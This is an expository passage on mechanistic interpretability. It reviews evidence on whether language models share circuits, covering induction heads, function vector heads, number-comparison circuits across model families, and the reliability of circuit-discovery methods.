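Researchers can't test a language model on every input, so evidence that two models share a circuit must come from selected prompts and interventions on parts of each model. The best-supported case is the induction head, which researchers have found in models of many sizes.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. In small transformers this takes two attention heads in different layers:

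1. When the model first reads "Dursley", a previous-token head copies information about the word before it, "Mrs", into that position.
2. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head searches for a position that followed "Mrs", finds "Dursley" there and raises its score.

The procedure works for any pair of words, even one that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to define induction heads by their behaviour. They gave models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score.

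"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, large or small, induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. The timing of the change did not match any scheduled change in the training settings.

In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, which rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the correct 500th token typically received about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th. The models also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, because "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice. Many kinds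 of learning could improve predictions of repeated text, but simple copying would produce this particular mistake.

A head can meet the behavioural definition of an induction head without depending on a previous-token head, so that dependence has to be checked separately in large models. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined the weights of Pythia models and found that heads with the induction attention pattern were more strongly connected to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers were. Induction heads therefore agree across models in function and timing, and at least within Pythia they also have the expected connections to previous-token heads. Trott adds that they tend to occur at similar relative depths.

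Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to see whether induction heads would form at a different time. A head decides where to attend by comparing a vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can see. In the modified architecture, each head could mix in the key from one position earlier:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

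Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. A single head can then perform both steps. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, now showed the improvement in using earlier text, and deeper models showed it sooner. This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers predicted the shift and then produced it.

### The same procedure without attention heads

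The modified architecture suggests that induction needs some way to combine neighbouring tokens, but not necessarily a previous-token head. Mamba, which has no attention heads, combines neighbouring tokens in another way. Wang and colleagues traced its induction circuit with path patching, which replaces the signal along one chosen route through a model and leaves the others unchanged. They used texts of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B, and took the replacement signals from a text with a different B.

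The running state in layer 17 of Mamba's 24 layers mattered most. The crucial input entered this state at the token after B. By then, a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, had combined A and B. When A appeared again, the model could use the stored pair to predict B.

Both architectures therefore store a token together with its predecessor and look the pair up later, although they use different parts to do this. Unlike the transformer, Mamba writes the pair into its state one token later than it needs to, and Wang and colleagues do not know why. Their comparison is qualitative and, like their comparison of features, cannot rule out that the agreement comes from the shared training text. But it makes the transformer architecture an unlikely explanation.

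### How much induction heads explain

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn from its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of it. In small attention-only models, removing these heads eliminated almost all of the benefit of earlier text. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence was mostly that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved.

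They also noted that the coincidence could mislead, because the models might have learned at the same point in training to pass results from one layer to the next, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once. Seeing the coincidence in many models makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a common cause of this kind, which would produce the coincidence in all of them.

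Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two candidate explanations for in-context learning, induction heads and function vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The prompts gave ten examples of a task and then a new case. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's activation over prompts for one task, then inserted the average into prompts with the examples' answers shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable.

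The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove function vector heads.

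To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on the new cases about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still caused a large drop. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in most of the larger models, although the gap narrowed as model size increased.

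Much of the dispute therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Induction heads do seem to help larger models predict later tokens in a long text, but they explain little of how these models learn a task from examples. In the smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads were about equally important for learning from examples, so a component can recur at every model size while its importance changes. A head's function can also change during training. Many function vector heads started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse.

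### Seeds, sizes and stages of training

The smallest step away from a single model is to change its seed. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He scored each head on a text of n tokens by the average share of attention it gave to the preceding token:

R = (the sum over i from 2 to n of A(i, i − 1)) / (n − 1)

Here A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives to token i − 1 when it processes token i. At all four sizes, the highest score in a model began to rise sharply around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form slightly later in training in other models, as expected if induction heads need previous-token heads.

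The curves of these scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly, so the common starting point of the rise is better evidence of agreement. The location of the heads varied more; in the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more sharply.

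In the Pythia circuits that Tigges and colleagues tracked, heads sometimes replaced one another while the procedure stayed the same. Makou and colleagues point out that this study compared whole heads and did not test whether the structural changes affected function. It is therefore unclear how much of the change was reorganisation within the models and how much came from the search picking out different parts of an unchanged mechanism.

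A circuit may also describe a model less well as training continues. Li and Subramani measured how consistently the same components mattered across examples of a task throughout OLMo-2-1B's training. Consistency peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined.

### Number comparison in three model families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared models from different developers. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model was at least 98% accurate. To find the heads responsible, they swapped the two numbers, which reverses the answer, and then restored one head's original activation. If z is the model's preference for the original answer, the head's effect is

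(z after restoring the head − z with swapped numbers) / (z with original numbers − z with swapped numbers)

An effect of 1 means that the head alone fully restores the original preference. The table gives the three largest effects in each model. It also shows whether yes and no cases were already separate before the top head's layer, judging by the two directions in which the activations varied most.

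| Model | Top head | Second | Third | Answers separate before the top head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 | No |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | Partly |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads seemed to produce the answer signal. Pushing such a head's output along its main direction steadily shifted the model's preference between yes and no. In Qwen2.5 3B, both main heads received their strongest input from the same head four layers earlier, and Qwen3 1.7B had a similar arrangement. In Llama and Gemma, the top head seemed only to pass on or amplify an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these two models spread the computation over many components, and that equally accurate models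 do not necessarily use the same mechanism.

The table supports this conclusion for Gemma, where no head stands out, but the support is weaker for Llama. Llama's top head has 2.6 times the effect of its second, while the ratio in Qwen2.5 7B is 1.7, so Llama's computation is more concentrated by this measure. The difference between the two models depends on whether the answers were separate earlier, and a signal can be present without lying along either of the two main directions. In Qwen3 1.7B, for example, a head two layers before the main ones already had an effect of 0.17.

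Llama and Gemma are also the two largest models in the study, so size could explain some of the difference. The researchers traced connections between heads in the Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma, because no clear set of heads emerged in those two. They acknowledge that a circuit might exist in a form their tools cannot isolate.

The only result common to all six models was that the first digit of each number had a large influence on the answer. But the first digit usually determines which of two random four-digit numbers is larger, so any accurate model would have to depend on it.

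### What agreement within a family is worth

Qwen's data or training recipe could produce one or two specialised heads in every Qwen model, even if transformers in general compare numbers differently. The four Qwen models are therefore little stronger evidence than one model would be for a claim about all transformers, and the support is closer to one family out of three than to four models out of six.

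The same agreement is more useful for narrower claims. If the claim is only that two heads in Qwen2.5 3B produce the answer signal, finding similar heads in three related models makes it less likely that the result was an accident of one training run. It also makes it reasonable to expect such heads in the next Qwen model, as long as the developer keeps the relevant parts of the recipe.

### Different circuits for the same computation

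Comparing circuits from two models assumes that repeating the search on one model would find much the same circuit. Makou and colleagues tested this assumption in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using an induction task. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should answer with the sixth word.

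The researchers varied only how common the words in the prompts were in Pythia's training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three fresh sets of prompts for each condition, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the signal along a connection with the signal from a scrambled prompt, and removes the connection if this barely changes the model's output.

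The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared connections. In every model, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for different bands. A researcher could easily have concluded that the models use different circuits to copy rare and common words.

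But the overlap was often low even between circuits for the same band. In the largest model, it averaged 0.385 for the same band and 0.366 for different bands. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the search, much as retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same model changes its latents.

### The transfer test

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other conditions' prompts and replaced the signals on every connection outside the circuit with signals from a scrambled prompt. In the largest model, circuits gave the right answer on 88% of prompts from their own condition and 86% of those from the others.

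A more targeted version of the test used only the connections that ACDC had selected in a single condition. The researchers added these to the connections common to all five conditions and measured how much accuracy improved. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = (average improvement in the other conditions) / (improvement in the circuit's own condition)

The extra connections kept most of their benefit in conditions other than their own. Connections that did something special for rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, where the extra connections added 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and 73.3 in the others. The same number of random connections added only 1 point.

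The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions preserved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in the four models above 70 million parameters. Those common to all five conditions were not enough. In the largest model, they preserved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, although they included connections from all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern. Finding the familiar heads in a model therefore doesn't guarantee finding everything the task needs.

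The circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more connections. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency on that task was 94% to 99%.

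They also exchanged activations between prompts at the position where the model gives its answer. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones. This is limited evidence that the model works out both answers in the same way, because the exchange worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the activation may already encode the answer, however the model reached it.

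### Could the test have detected a real difference?

To check whether the test would always find circuits interchangeable, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. Each prompt began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

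Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing neurons did the reverse. So before they searched for circuits, the researchers knew that the two rules relied on different parts of those six models.

| | Word-copying task, across frequency bands | Two known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
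| Overlap between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

In the control, which had two real mechanisms, transfer disappeared, as expected. This makes the high transfer in Pythia much more convincing, because the test would probably have given a different result if Pythia had used separate mechanisms of this kind. The control is limited because its networks were small and its two rules were very different. The transfer test could also miss differences inside a component, and advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

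### How the evaluation can hide missing parts

The result also depends on what a researcher leaves intact when testing a circuit. Suppose a head sends signals to 50 later components and the circuit includes only one of these connections. A strict test disrupts the other 49, while a looser test keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on the connections common to all five conditions. The looser test gave accuracies 22 to 85 percentage points higher, with the largest gap in the largest model. It can therefore make an incomplete circuit look faithful, that is, able to reproduce the full model's behaviour on the task by itself. Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use the looser kind of test. When such studies report faithful circuits in several models, the agreement may partly reflect connections outside the reported circuits.

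### When several circuits are correct

Some disagreement between searches may be unavoidable because a network can contain more than one valid circuit. Makou and colleagues describe a study by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. One circuit could also have several valid interpretations, and one network could match several algorithms under the usual causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer.

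Redundancy could cause two models with identical mechanisms to yield different circuits. If two heads supply the same information, a search can discard either one, and a tiny difference in the prompts may determine which. Earlier studies that Makou and colleagues cite also found backup heads, which become more active when a researcher disables an important head.

The Pythia results suggest that the problem is not limited to toy networks. But they do not show whether the larger models contain several complete routes or one route that ACDC can trim in several ways. To find out, a researcher would have to disable whole circuits selectively and see whether the others still work.

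The opposite error is also possible, because the same heads can appear in two circuits that do not compute the answer in quite the same way. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that name mover heads in the Susan-and-Mary task can keep their general role while using different internal signals for differently worded prompts.

### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks that recurred reliably but were not specific to their tasks. For each example of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the components they selected for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of layers that contain the neurons) and once with individual neurons.

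Specificity was measured by comparing the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| Unit | Typical share of one example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks but not consistent. In Gemma 2 2B, the latents of a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons, so using them instead did not solve the problem.

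Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If each circuit were a random 10% of the components, the expected overlap would be about 0.05 (0.01/0.19). Any two of these circuits therefore look closely related compared with chance, even those for addition and science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task.

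The choice of method affected the circuits even more than the choice of task did. When Li and Subramani estimated the components' effects with a second method, the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Studies that use different methods on different models could therefore find different circuits even if the models work alike.

Addition was the one clear exception to the lack of specificity. When the researchers removed only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. A circuit of heads and MLP blocks can therefore contain parts that matter mainly for one task, but the overall overlap between circuits does not reveal them.

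Random components are therefore too easy a baseline for comparisons between models. A researcher should also compare the first model's circuit for one task with the second model's circuit for an unrelated task. If these circuits overlap as much as the two models' circuits for the same task, the agreement may reflect components that the models use for almost every task.

Greater overlap does not necessarily mean that circuits can replace one another. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), most pairs of circuits for editing strings of symbols overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting symbols overlapped more, by 0.36 to 0.42, but performed worse on other tasks than the remaining circuits did.

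Overlap between tasks can also vary with model size. Li and Subramani cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium, in which the Susan-and-Mary circuit shared 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) includes a preliminary analysis of larger versions, which compared the ten most important heads for each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although heads that copy the answer seemed to play a role in both.

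### Which comparisons can show that circuits are the same

Circuit structure alone is weak evidence for or against a shared mechanism. Two circuits may have similar parts because many tasks use those parts or because of the search method, and they may have different parts because the search chose between equivalent routes. A structural match is stronger evidence if it is closer than matches between circuits for unrelated tasks. A mismatch is stronger evidence if repeated searches on each model agree much better than searches on different models do.

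Functional tests are better because they measure what the parts do. Two heads that both continue random repeated sequences do the same job on those sequences, wherever they are in their models. To show that the heads are equally important, a researcher must also remove them and separate their effect from that of correlated heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did. Even then, two components can produce the same effect in different ways, so these tests support the claim that they share a function, but not necessarily a mechanism.

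Causal exchange can support the more specific claim that two models can use a signal in the same way. Researchers replace a signal in one model with the corresponding signal from the other and check whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. Transferring a circuit between types of prompt is easy because the model stays the same. To transfer a signal between models, researchers must first learn a map from one activation space to the other, as in Grant's experiments with counting networks, and a flexible map could simply learn the right answers.

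Induction heads would suit such a test because their rule applies to any tokens. A researcher could train the map on some tokens and test it on others, so that it could not succeed by memorising answers. The exchanged signal should come from the previous-token head rather than a late layer that already contains the answer. If the second model then copied the token indicated by the first model's signal, the two models would share an intermediate step as well as a result. As with stitching, the researcher should also run the same exchange within each model as a control.
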